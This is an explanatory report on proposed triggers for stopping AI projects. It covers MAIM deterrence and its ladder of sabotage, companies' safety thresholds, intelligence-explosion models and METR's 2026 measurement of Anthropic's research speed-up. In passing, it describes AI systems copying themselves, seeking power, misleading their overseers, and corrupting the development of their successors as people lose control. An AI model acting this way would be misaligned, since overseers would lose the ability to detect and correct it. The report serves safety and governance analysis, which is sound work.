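# Proposed criteria for when an AI project becomes an intolerable threat

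## What a trigger for preventive action is and what it must do

A trigger is a condition that, once an AI project meets it, is supposed to prompt action to stop or limit that project. AI companies, scientists and military strategists have proposed several since 2023. Some concern what a system can do, such as copy itself to new computers or help a person make a biological weapon. Others concern what a company does with its systems, how far it has pulled ahead of its rivals, or how many specialised chips it has gathered in one place. They are competing answers to the question of which fact about an AI project would justify a government or a company in stopping it.

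*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the promise AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to set out thresholds at which severe risks from a model, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines* (Gray, 2007), a monograph for the US Army War College, uses the same word in describing a state that attacks to stop a rival from changing the balance of power in a way the attacker would find intolerable. The same fact about an AI project could be used both by a company to judge the risks of its own model and by a state to justify attacking another country.

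### Preventive and pre-emptive action

Gray wanted to separate two ideas that officials had run together after the attacks of September 2001. To pre-empt is to strike first against an attack that has already begun or is very credibly imminent. The enemy has chosen war, and the defender can only try to disrupt the blow or wait for it to land. Prevention is discretionary. The state that acts fears what will happen later if it does nothing now, and the further off the danger lies, the more guesswork goes into judging its size and date. (Gray adds a weaker case, precautionary war, which a state wages merely because it suspects that a threat might one day emerge.)

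By these definitions, almost every proposed trigger for AI is preventive. When a laboratory hands its research over to AI systems, or trains a model that could help with a pathogen, nobody has yet decided to attack, and the harm might come from an accident the laboratory wants to avoid. The terms used in the debate sometimes obscure this. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls the sabotage of a rival's AI project "preemption" and compares it with American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme, although both are prevention by Gray's definitions.

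The label matters because prevention needs more justification. Gray thinks prevention is justified only very occasionally, under certain conditions. The state must expect other instruments to fail and judge the danger too great to tolerate. It must also expect the gains to far exceed the losses and military success to be highly probable. It should have some support from other countries, although he would not let a lack of support veto action. He does not require perfect intelligence because, he argues, a state that insisted on it could rarely act. A trigger is an attempt to settle in advance which danger is too great to tolerate. The state must still assess the likely losses, the chance of success and the support of allies when the time comes, and a proposal that treats crossing the line as sufficient reason to strike omits that assessment.

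In *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, the philosopher Vergara distinguishes pre-emptive from preventive war by how certain the coming wrong is, rather than how near it is in time. If this is right, a fact that made disaster almost certain would be a strong trigger even if the disaster were years away. None of the candidate triggers for AI comes near that standard, since well-informed people still disagree about what would follow from each of them.

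### Who would act

The developer usually knows a project best and can stop it most easily. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed the release of its newest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and urged the federal government to provide for pauses in training. The pause covers general release, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), but a model withheld from customers still exists on the company's computers.

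A government can order an AI company to take precautions it would not take voluntarily. California has proposed measures that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The parties to a treaty might also act together against a country that defied it. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international moratorium whose signatories would be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike, as David Abecassis recounts in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025).

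That leaves a rival state acting on its own, which knows the least about the project and has the crudest tools. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, is the fullest proposal of this sort. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper calls its proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

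Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, threatens its rivals' survival whether or not it can control the result. If it loses control, it endangers everyone, and if it keeps control, it can dominate its rivals. Rivals therefore have reason to disable the project before it succeeds. They also have the means, since large datacenters are hard to bury and hackers and insiders can get into them. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the leading AI powers are already in this standoff, which did not need a treaty to create it.

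Their escalation ladder starts with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, and then to open cyberattacks on datacenters or the power plants that supply them. The next steps are physical strikes on the same targets, which they think are probably unnecessary, and then broader hostilities, including threats to assets unrelated to AI. They deny advocating attacks and compare their work to Cold War analysis of nuclear deterrence, which was not a call for nuclear war.

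It is much less clear what would start a state up this ladder. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its project if any rival believes that the project poses an unacceptable risk, so the trigger is the rival's belief. They do want states to distinguish "destabilizing" projects from datacenters that merely serve consumers, with inspections to help. Their main example of a destabilizing activity is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all AI research and development and each generation builds the next. But a rival may act on less than that. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AI race, because a state has a motive for it as soon as it believes, even wrongly, that advanced AI would let an adversary dominate it.

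### Frontier safety frameworks

AI companies have published their triggers in policies called frontier safety frameworks. Each framework sets out the developer's capability thresholds, which are the levels of AI ability at which stronger measures must apply, and what the developer will do when a model reaches them. The evaluation nonprofit METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve such policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

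In a typical framework, the company picks a dangerous capability, works out how it could lead to severe harm, and tests its models for it before release and often during training. If a model comes close to having that capability, the company tightens security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to prevent theft, and restricts what users can get from the model. Crossing the company's threshold ordinarily leads to a halt only if these protections are not ready or fall short. Nine of the twelve policies contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development.

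Part of this has since passed into regulation. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and describe their thresholds. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are asked to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

Outsiders have trouble telling whether a company has crossed its own risk thresholds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies' safety frameworks are the most detailed voluntary risk management in use, but they typically lack the numerical risk thresholds found in aviation or nuclear power. Few outsiders have assessed whether companies comply with them, according to the report. Anterola and colleagues add that companies often rely on private internal tests, and that a firm with vague thresholds pressures stricter competitors to match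 it.

That pressure has already led to the loss of one of the scheme's firmest promises. Anthropic's policy was among the eight that METR listed as having conditions for halting development. From its first version, it had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as reinforcing what had worked and making its decisions more transparent. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described it as the end of a "binary trigger", and cited an executive's reasoning that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Nine months after the replacement, the company nevertheless delayed a release.

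### Where the candidates came from

Much of the list was in place by the spring of 2024. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of leading scientists and governance experts, held a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March of that year, and 24 participants signed a statement. They included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. On the second day, the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI.

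IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five lines:

- No AI system should be able to make copies or better versions of itself unless people expressly approve and help.
- No AI system should act to increase its own power unduly.
- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
- No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
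- No AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

Unlike the other lines, the line on deception protects the monitoring, since a system that crossed it could cross the others undetected. The signatories put the burden of proof on developers and asked governments to register large training runs, but they set no numerical threshold for any line. The sanction they specified was to deny global market access to countries whose rules did not meet a global standard.

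A year later Hendrycks and colleagues offered a shorter list. They reject "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as a basis for policy because people use the term in too many ways, and they ask governments to watch three abilities instead: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research. They tie automated research most directly to deterrence between great powers. For virology and much of hacking, they stress the danger of terrorism, and their remedy is to keep chips and model weights out of the wrong hands rather than to sabotage projects.

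The companies' frameworks cover nearly the same concerns. METR found that the most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and that only some policies include autonomous replication. The idea of a decisive lead comes instead from writing about strategy and superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination".

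These candidates fall into four kinds, according to what an observer would have to establish.

| Kind of trigger | Example | What an observer must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Input | More than a set number of AI chips in one place | How many chips there are, and where |
| Activity | AI systems doing AI research without people | What the chips are doing, and how much people still contribute |
| Capability | A model that could replicate on its own, or give a novice real help with a pathogen | What the model could do if someone tried hard to make it |
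| Outcome | A lead large enough to dominate all rivals | How several secret projects compare, and what the leader could do with the gap |

The facts further down the table are closer to the harm and generally harder to see from outside. A hall full of chips is weak evidence of a threat, because the same hardware can run a chatbot. A decisive lead is nearly conclusive, but a rival that waits for one has by definition lost the means to respond. A threshold's wording can also change which kind of trigger it is. Anterola and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattack depends on additional expected harm, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

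### What a usable line requires

A red line is a trigger that someone announces in advance so that others will stay short of it. Abecassis, writing for MIRI, takes a seven-point checklist from the theory of deterrence, and three of the points concern the line itself. The feared act must be impossible without crossing it. The party that makes the threat must be able to monitor it. And that party must be able to communicate it clearly. (The other points concern the threat behind the line: whether the means and the will are credible, whether the cost outweighs the gain, and whether the other side responds to costs at all.)

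His example is Taiwan. The United States wants to deter a Chinese attack on the island, and the implicit line is the start of that attack. China cannot invade without crossing it, and both sides understand roughly where it is, even though the United States is deliberately vague about how it would respond.

AI research has no such moment, in his view. A laboratory can automate its work in small steps, none of which would justify a strike, and the speed-up researchers get from AI rises smoothly. Monitoring also poses a circular problem. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to gain the right to inspect each other's projects by threatening sabotage, but a state that cannot yet inspect does not know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals routinely, and they deny that a line must be exact to deter. A developer that watches only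 itself avoids part of the problem because it has nobody to warn, but it still needs a threshold that a dangerous model cannot evade and that its own tests can detect.

None of these conditions sets a deadline. A trigger that an agency detects reliably but a year late can be monitored, and is useless. The response-window test supplies the missing clock. It is this report's own device, not a standard that any government or company has adopted:

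*time to see + time to decide + time to act < time to harm*

Time to see runs from when the project crosses the trigger until the actor knows about the crossing. Time to decide then runs until the actor has chosen a response, and time to act until that response has taken effect. Time to harm, also called the response window, runs from the crossing to the last moment at which action could still prevent the harm. That moment may come well before anyone suffers the harm.

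In an example with invented numbers, a state is watching a rival's laboratory, and the trigger is the laboratory handing all its research to AI systems, which happens on day 0. The state's spies need 60 days to establish this, its leaders need 20 to decide, and its hackers need 30 to stop the work, for a total of 110 days. If the laboratory would gain an unstoppable lead on day 180, the trigger passes with 70 days to spare. If the lead would come on day 90, the trigger fails by 20 days, and a faster decision would not fix this, because detecting the handover and stopping the work already take 90 days. The laboratory's own managers might know within a day, decide within a week and shut everything down two days later. For them the same trigger passes in both cases, if they want to stop.

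Real estimates of the window differ by more than that factor of two. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, and that Abecassis thinks it could take days to weeks.

Time to act can also be a misleading measure, because sabotage may slow a project without stopping it. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have, and he expects developers to restore a sabotaged model from a saved copy. Suppose the hackers in the example only halve the laboratory's speed from day 110. The remaining 70 days of work then take 140, and the lead arrives on day 250 instead of day 180. Hendrycks and Khoja would count this delay as useful, since each step up the escalation ladder signals resolve and drains the rival's resources. But the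 delay prevents the harm only if the state uses the extra 70 days to take further action.

The state could instead have chosen an earlier trigger, such as the installation of the chips. Suppose the laboratory installed them 200 days before it automated its research, and satellites revealed them within 30 days. Even in the fast case, the window is then 290 days, and the state needs 80 days to detect the chips, decide and act. But when it installed the chips, the laboratory had done only what the owner of an ordinary commercial datacenter might also do. Abecassis would accept this drawback. He proposes drawing the line at advanced chip fabrication or at the concentration of computing power, and concedes that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

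## Fully automated AI research as a trigger

Hendrycks and colleagues single out fully automated AI research because it could cause both outcomes they fear, a loss of control and a lead that no rival could close.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe how people could lose control of AI. As people do less of the research, they lose the opportunities and expertise to find faults, and a system with harmful aims could corrupt the development of its successors. Hinton, Bengio and staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft co-wrote the paper, so part of the warning comes from the industry that is automating the research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that larger jumps between one model and the next would remove society's chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

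Hendrycks and colleagues go further, writing that if people start such a process at full speed with today's safeguards, loss of control is "highly likely and the default". They compare this with the first atomic test, for which the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. They give no calculation for their own estimate of the risk, so the comparison shows only how much the stakes worry them.

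Fully automated AI research could turn a small lead into a runaway one. Suppose two laboratories are three months apart, and each will automate its research when it reaches the same point. If automation makes research ten times faster, the leader will make 30 months' worth of progress before the follower can automate its own. That lead would not necessarily give it weapons its rivals could not counter.

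### Where assistance ends and recursion begins

An intelligence recursion differs from the AI-assisted research that companies do now because people no longer take part. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer with an AI system that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. The developer makes 10,000 copies, which together supply as much labour as a million human researchers. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, they write, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

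The figure of a million is plausible. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). In one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person up to eight hours. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would do 20 million researcher-days of work a day, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. By comparison, frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI researchers would need no more computing power than today's models, which may be wrong.

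Companies say they have not reached this point. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's models can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing which problems to pursue. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

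People who agree that recursive self-improvement is dangerous do not always agree on what counts as it. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes a working group at a FAR.AI meeting in October 2026 that was asked to list the conditions under which starting the process would make sense. The members soon found that they had to decide whether the term applies when people still do some steps, as they do today, and whether it applies when the AI does everything and people only supply hardware and approve its proposals. Someone who approves plans they cannot follow may add nothing to the AI's decision, so a laboratory could require human approval at every step and still be running what is effectively recursive self-improvement.

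### The feedback model

The speed of a recursion would depend on two opposing effects. Better AI systems do more research, which speeds up the next improvement. But the easy discoveries come first, so each improvement takes more research than the last. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued from past data that the feedback could overcome the diminishing returns. They and later authors concentrate on software, meaning algorithms, data and code, because a laboratory can use better software almost at once, whereas new chips and datacenters take years.

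Researchers summarize the balance with r, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research input (all the research effort that has gone into the field so far) doubles once.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that research effort grows in proportion to software capability. To double capability once, cumulative input must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the AI workforce has also become twice as productive, which halves the time the work takes:

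*time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the last doubling*

At r = 1 the two forces cancel out, and every doubling takes the same amount of time. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more if r is below 1.

Suppose the first doubling takes three months. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, so the first five take 3.0, 2.7, 2.4, 2.1 and 1.9 months, or about 12 months in all. At r = 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the last, so the first five take 3.0, 4.0, 5.4, 7.3 and 9.8 months, or about 30 months in all. In both cases, the software ends up 32 times better. The next five doublings take less than seven months at r = 1.2 and nearly eleven years at r = 0.7.

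### What r might be

Researchers estimate r from a field's history by comparing how fast its software improved with how fast its research effort grew. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates that each year AI systems have become about 2.5 times more efficient and the research staff at the leading laboratories has grown about 2.4 times. On a logarithmic scale, this gives an r of 1.07.

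Tadepalli compares this with several earlier estimates. The lowest comes from Erdil and colleagues, who studied computer chess, and the highest central estimate comes from Ho and Whitfill, who studied language models. Ho and Whitfill also studied computer vision, as did Davidson and Houlden. Eth and Davidson give only a range, 1 to 4. The last two columns of the table show the results of the formula above for each central estimate, again assuming that the first doubling takes three months.

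| Estimate | Central r | Range | Five doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 20 months | 62 months |
| Tadepalli, AI efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 14 months | 25 months |
| Davidson and Houlden, computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 12 months | 19 months |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 12 months | 17 months |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 9 months | 10 months |

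Most of the central estimates are above 1, but every range except the one for language models extends below 1. At the lowest value in the table, 0.4, five doublings would take about 25 years.

Chan and colleagues list reasons why the estimates of r could be too high or too low. Computing power grew quickly over the same period, so some of the progress credited to researchers may be due to that growth, which would make r too high. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which could distort the result either way.

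Using averages from Ho and Whitfill, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months of full automation, if r held steady and nothing else slowed it. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The ratio r is how strongly progress responds to extra researchers, divided by how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The averages for these are 1.40 and 1.01, and the 17-month estimate depends on the first value as well as on r. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, but Ord and Tadepalli both cap this value at 1 because people working side by side duplicate each other's efforts. With a value of 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. That is still very fast, but the extra six months would give anyone trying to intervene considerably more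 time.

### Acceleration without full automation

Tadepalli also gives a reason to question the "fully" in "fully automated". The model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks. Improving efficiency alone is not enough, because the tasks that AI still cannot do limit overall progress. Nor is improving capability alone, since a fixed stock of chips then has to be spread over more tasks.

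In this model, progress can accelerate without limit even though people always do some of the work, provided their share shrinks and efficiency rises fast enough. A laboratory could therefore be deep in a self-sustaining acceleration while its staff truthfully reported that people still did some of the research, and a trigger that requires full automation would not be met.

Tadepalli then checks both conditions against recent data. The length of task that leading models can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, and each doubling should automate about 60% of the research work people still do. Capability therefore improves fast enough in 85% of simulations that vary the uncertain inputs. Efficiency does so in only 56%, and both conditions hold in 49%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

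The more useful result may be that the rate of efficiency progress matters most. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those with the fastest fifth did. A government that wanted to know how dangerous automated research had become would need to know how quickly unreleased models were getting cheaper to run, which is information only the companies have.

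### Shortages of computing power and time

Research also needs experiments, which use the same scarce chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu ask how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. If they can do so easily, an explosion requires r above 1, the familiar condition. If they cannot, the supply of chips caps research output, however many AI researchers a laboratory runs. An explosion would then require each discovery to make later ones so much easier that human researchers alone would already have caused an explosion. That has not happened, so on this assumption the objection is close to decisive.

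Nobody yet knows which assumption is right. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited evidence suggests that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at full scale, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small ones, and automated researchers might learn to do it better. Tadepalli's simulations do not show which assumption is right, because they include the computing power that runs the automated researchers but leave out what the experiments use.

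People can be a bottleneck too. Anthropic reports that human review began to hold up work once its models were writing code faster. The company could speed up the research by reviewing less, but this would weaken oversight.

Training also takes time, and Chan and colleagues note that a large run can take three months or more. The simple feedback formula assumes that a better system goes back to work as soon as someone thinks of the improvement. In the standard equations, capability reaches infinity by a fixed date when r is above 1. Ord shows that this cannot happen if each trip around the loop takes some minimum time. Capability can still grow faster than exponentially, because each generation can be a bigger advance than the last. Ord expects the most explosive phase to end when developers can no longer shorten the loop.

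A minimum loop time limits how many generations can go by before an intervention takes effect. In the hypothetical example of the rival state, spying, deciding and acting took 110 days. If every generation needed a three-month training run, the laboratory could finish only one in that time. But developers can also improve a model after its initial training, which takes less time, and better methods could make full training runs shorter. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

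### Weeks, months or years

Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months to years. They attribute to Abecassis an estimate of days to weeks, which overstates their disagreement with him. In his essay for MIRI, he writes only that "others find it plausible" that a recursion could go too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. He himself objects that a state which waits until automated researchers are at work has waited as long as it possibly could, however fast the recursion goes.

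The feedback model helps to show what they disagree about. A high r cannot by itself produce a takeoff in weeks. No doubling can take less than half as long as the one before, so if the first takes three months, the first five must take nearly six months, however high r is. For a takeoff in weeks, the first doubling must be very short, which means research must speed up sharply at the moment of the handover.

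Software efficiency might improve 32-fold before sabotage takes effect. Chan and colleagues use a current doubling time of about 4.5 months, and Tadepalli's central figure implies about nine. If the handover immediately makes research ten times faster, as in the MAIM illustration, and r is 1.2, five doublings (a 32-fold improvement) take about 55 days with the shorter doubling time and about 110 with the longer one. In the invented example, the spies needed 60 days to establish that the handover had happened, and the sabotage took effect on day 110. The improvement would be complete before the spies report with the shorter doubling time, and on the day the sabotage takes effect with the longer one.

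Limits on computing power and training time could increase these figures considerably, and Hendrycks and Khoja's longer window depends on such a delay. It also depends on how much improvement superintelligence requires, which nobody knows. If it takes ten doublings instead of five, the wait at r = 1.2 is only about 50% longer. The models mostly measure efficiency, and Ord points out that an explosion in efficiency amounts to having many more researchers of the same quality. Chan and colleagues concede that there is no agreed way to combine "cheaper" and "smarter" in a single measure.

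On this evidence, a state might have months after a handover but could not count on them. Hendrycks and Khoja partly allow for this. They write that if recursion proves too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, the inspections they propose could still support earlier lines with wider safety margins. This concedes much of the point made by Abecassis, who also wants to draw the line earlier.

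### What the companies' thresholds measure

Developers would be the first to know if AI took over their research. Their frontier safety frameworks use two kinds of test. One measures how much of the researchers' work AI could do, and the other measures how much faster AI is progressing.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July 2026, includes both a test of work and a test of speed, and meeting either is enough. The company meets the test of work if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. It meets the test of speed if it sees or expects AI capabilities improving at twice the earlier rate, automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, and further acceleration seems likely if the trend continues. The earlier rate is the fastest that Anthropic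 saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research.

Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding test. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double speed, the company would make two years' progress in one, for an 81-fold gain. Anthropic reworded the threshold after readers of an earlier version thought it might mean doubling researchers' productivity. Productivity could double well before the rate of progress does, because chips and experiments may still limit the work.

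OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set its "critical" level at fully automated AI research. It gave two signs of this: an AI agent that was superhuman as a research scientist, and progress, sustained for several months, fast enough to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 set separate thresholds for acceleration and automation. A model met the first if its use had made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and the second if it could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

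Under these wordings, a laboratory could cross one company's threshold long before another's. A laboratory progressing three times as fast as before would meet Anthropic's test of speed but not OpenAI's, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether three times was "substantially" faster. OpenAI's test of work described a single outstanding researcher, Google DeepMind's described a team, and Anthropic's described the whole research staff.

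The tests of speed also differ in when a company would notice. OpenAI's required several months of rapid progress, and three months at five times the normal pace amounts to 15 months of ordinary progress. Anthropic can act sooner because its test counts acceleration that it expects as well as acceleration that it has observed. The cost is that a forecast is a matter of judgement, which outsiders find harder to check than a measurement. (Whether Anthropic's own progress had already doubled was among the questions METR examined in November 2026.)

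Crossing these thresholds does not necessarily halt development. Once its threshold is reached, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep complete records of its critical AI development work, systematically check its models' behaviour, and publish risk reports reviewed by an outside expert. It also recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models will not cause a catastrophe, but does not unconditionally commit to doing so itself. Under OpenAI's stricter 2025 framework, the company was to halt further development at the critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

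A foreign government could apply few of these tests from outside. Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and Chan and colleagues warn that research could become largely automated without anyone outside knowing. They want governments to consider requiring regular reports on how much of the research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving and how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and AI labour. They say current reporting laws either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify what to report.

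### Whether to start

Even a developer that knew exactly where the line was might choose to cross it because it expected a rival to do so. Conitzer models this as a game between two players, which could be companies or countries. Each decides whether to start a process of recursive self-improvement. A player that starts one gains a benefit of 1, and one process alone does expected damage *d* to both players. Conitzer considers two extremes. In one, two processes do twice the damage of one. In the other, the danger depends only on the technology, so either every such process ends in disaster or none does, and a second process adds no risk.

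| | Damage adds up | Damage does not add up |
|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1 − 2*d* each | 1 − *d* each |
| Only one starts | 1 − *d* for the starter, −*d* for the other | 1 − *d* for the starter, −*d* for the other |
| Neither starts | 0 each | 0 each |

Suppose first that damage adds up. Starting then changes a player's own result by 1 − *d*, whatever the other does. If *d* is ¼, both start, and both are better off than if neither had. If *d* is ¾, each still does better by starting, but both end up with −½ instead of the 0 they would get if neither started. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma that people often invoke when discussing an AI race. If *d* is 1½, starting hurts the starter more than it helps, so neither player has a reason to start.

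Suppose *d* is 1½ and a second player starting adds no further damage. A player whose rival has not started should not start either. But once the rival has started, the other player does better by starting too, because the benefit improves its result from −1½ to −½. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one in which neither starts and one in which both do. Conitzer compares the players to two people who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if the other did not, but once one has, the other cannot save the house by abstaining. He suggests that habit could lead them to the bad outcome if they used to light tiny, harmless candles and carried on when only large ones were available.

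The two games call for different kinds of trigger. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with *d* at ¾, a player gains ¼ by starting, so an expected penalty of more than ¼ would deter it. MAIM relies on this sort of threat. In the flammable house, a player that trusts its neighbour to hold back will do the same without a threat, but it needs a way to see whether the neighbour has started. If it believes the neighbour has started, a penalty must exceed the full benefit of 1 to deter it.

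Conitzer simplifies by setting the benefit of a rival's process to 0, and notes that it could be positive or negative without changing his argument. That holds if the rival's process affects a player equally whether or not the player starts one too. But Hendrycks and Khoja's central fear is that a state without superintelligence would be at the mercy of a state that had it. Suppose the damage from each process adds up, *d* is 1½, and a player suffers further harm if only its rival starts a process. If that further harm exceeds ½, a player that expects its rival to start does better by starting too. Fear of domination can therefore produce a race even when each process does more harm than good to the player that starts it.

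The game also assumes that starting happens at a single moment. Conitzer acknowledges that there may be no such moment, but adds that people could create one by defining a clear red line. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A careful tenant of the flammable house would behave the same way. Anthropic also says that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer that secretly continued during a pause could take the lead.

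## How one company's research acceleration was measured in 2026

Between August and November 2026, Anthropic and METR both tried to determine whether AI had doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, the speed threshold in the company's safety policy. The episode provides real dates for a delay that the example of spies and hackers only illustrated. Conditions for detection were favourable because Anthropic had published its threshold, was monitoring for it, and gave outsiders access to do the same.

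### What METR could examine

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews with employees and a review of internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

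The data covered models that Anthropic had not released. METR learned when models had become available to most of the staff, as Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). That date matters because a model can help build its successor long before any customer sees it. METR controlled the analysis but depended on Anthropic for the data, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models.

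### The size of the speed-up

Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The judgement applies to well-specified tasks, where someone can state the goal clearly and grade the result. Some of the team disagreed, and METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup was 1.3 times or 3 times.

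The only evidence outsiders can see is a benchmark index. The research group Epoch AI designed the Epoch Capabilities Index to combine many benchmarks into one score, and Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed-up | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 | 1.3 to 3 would not surprise METR |
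| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with all developers' models | 1.4 | – |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how difficulty is assumed to vary among the tasks, and METR said that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. That range means Anthropic made between about 13 and 35 months' worth of progress at its old pace in a year.

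METR offered two explanations for why including other developers' models lowered the result to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

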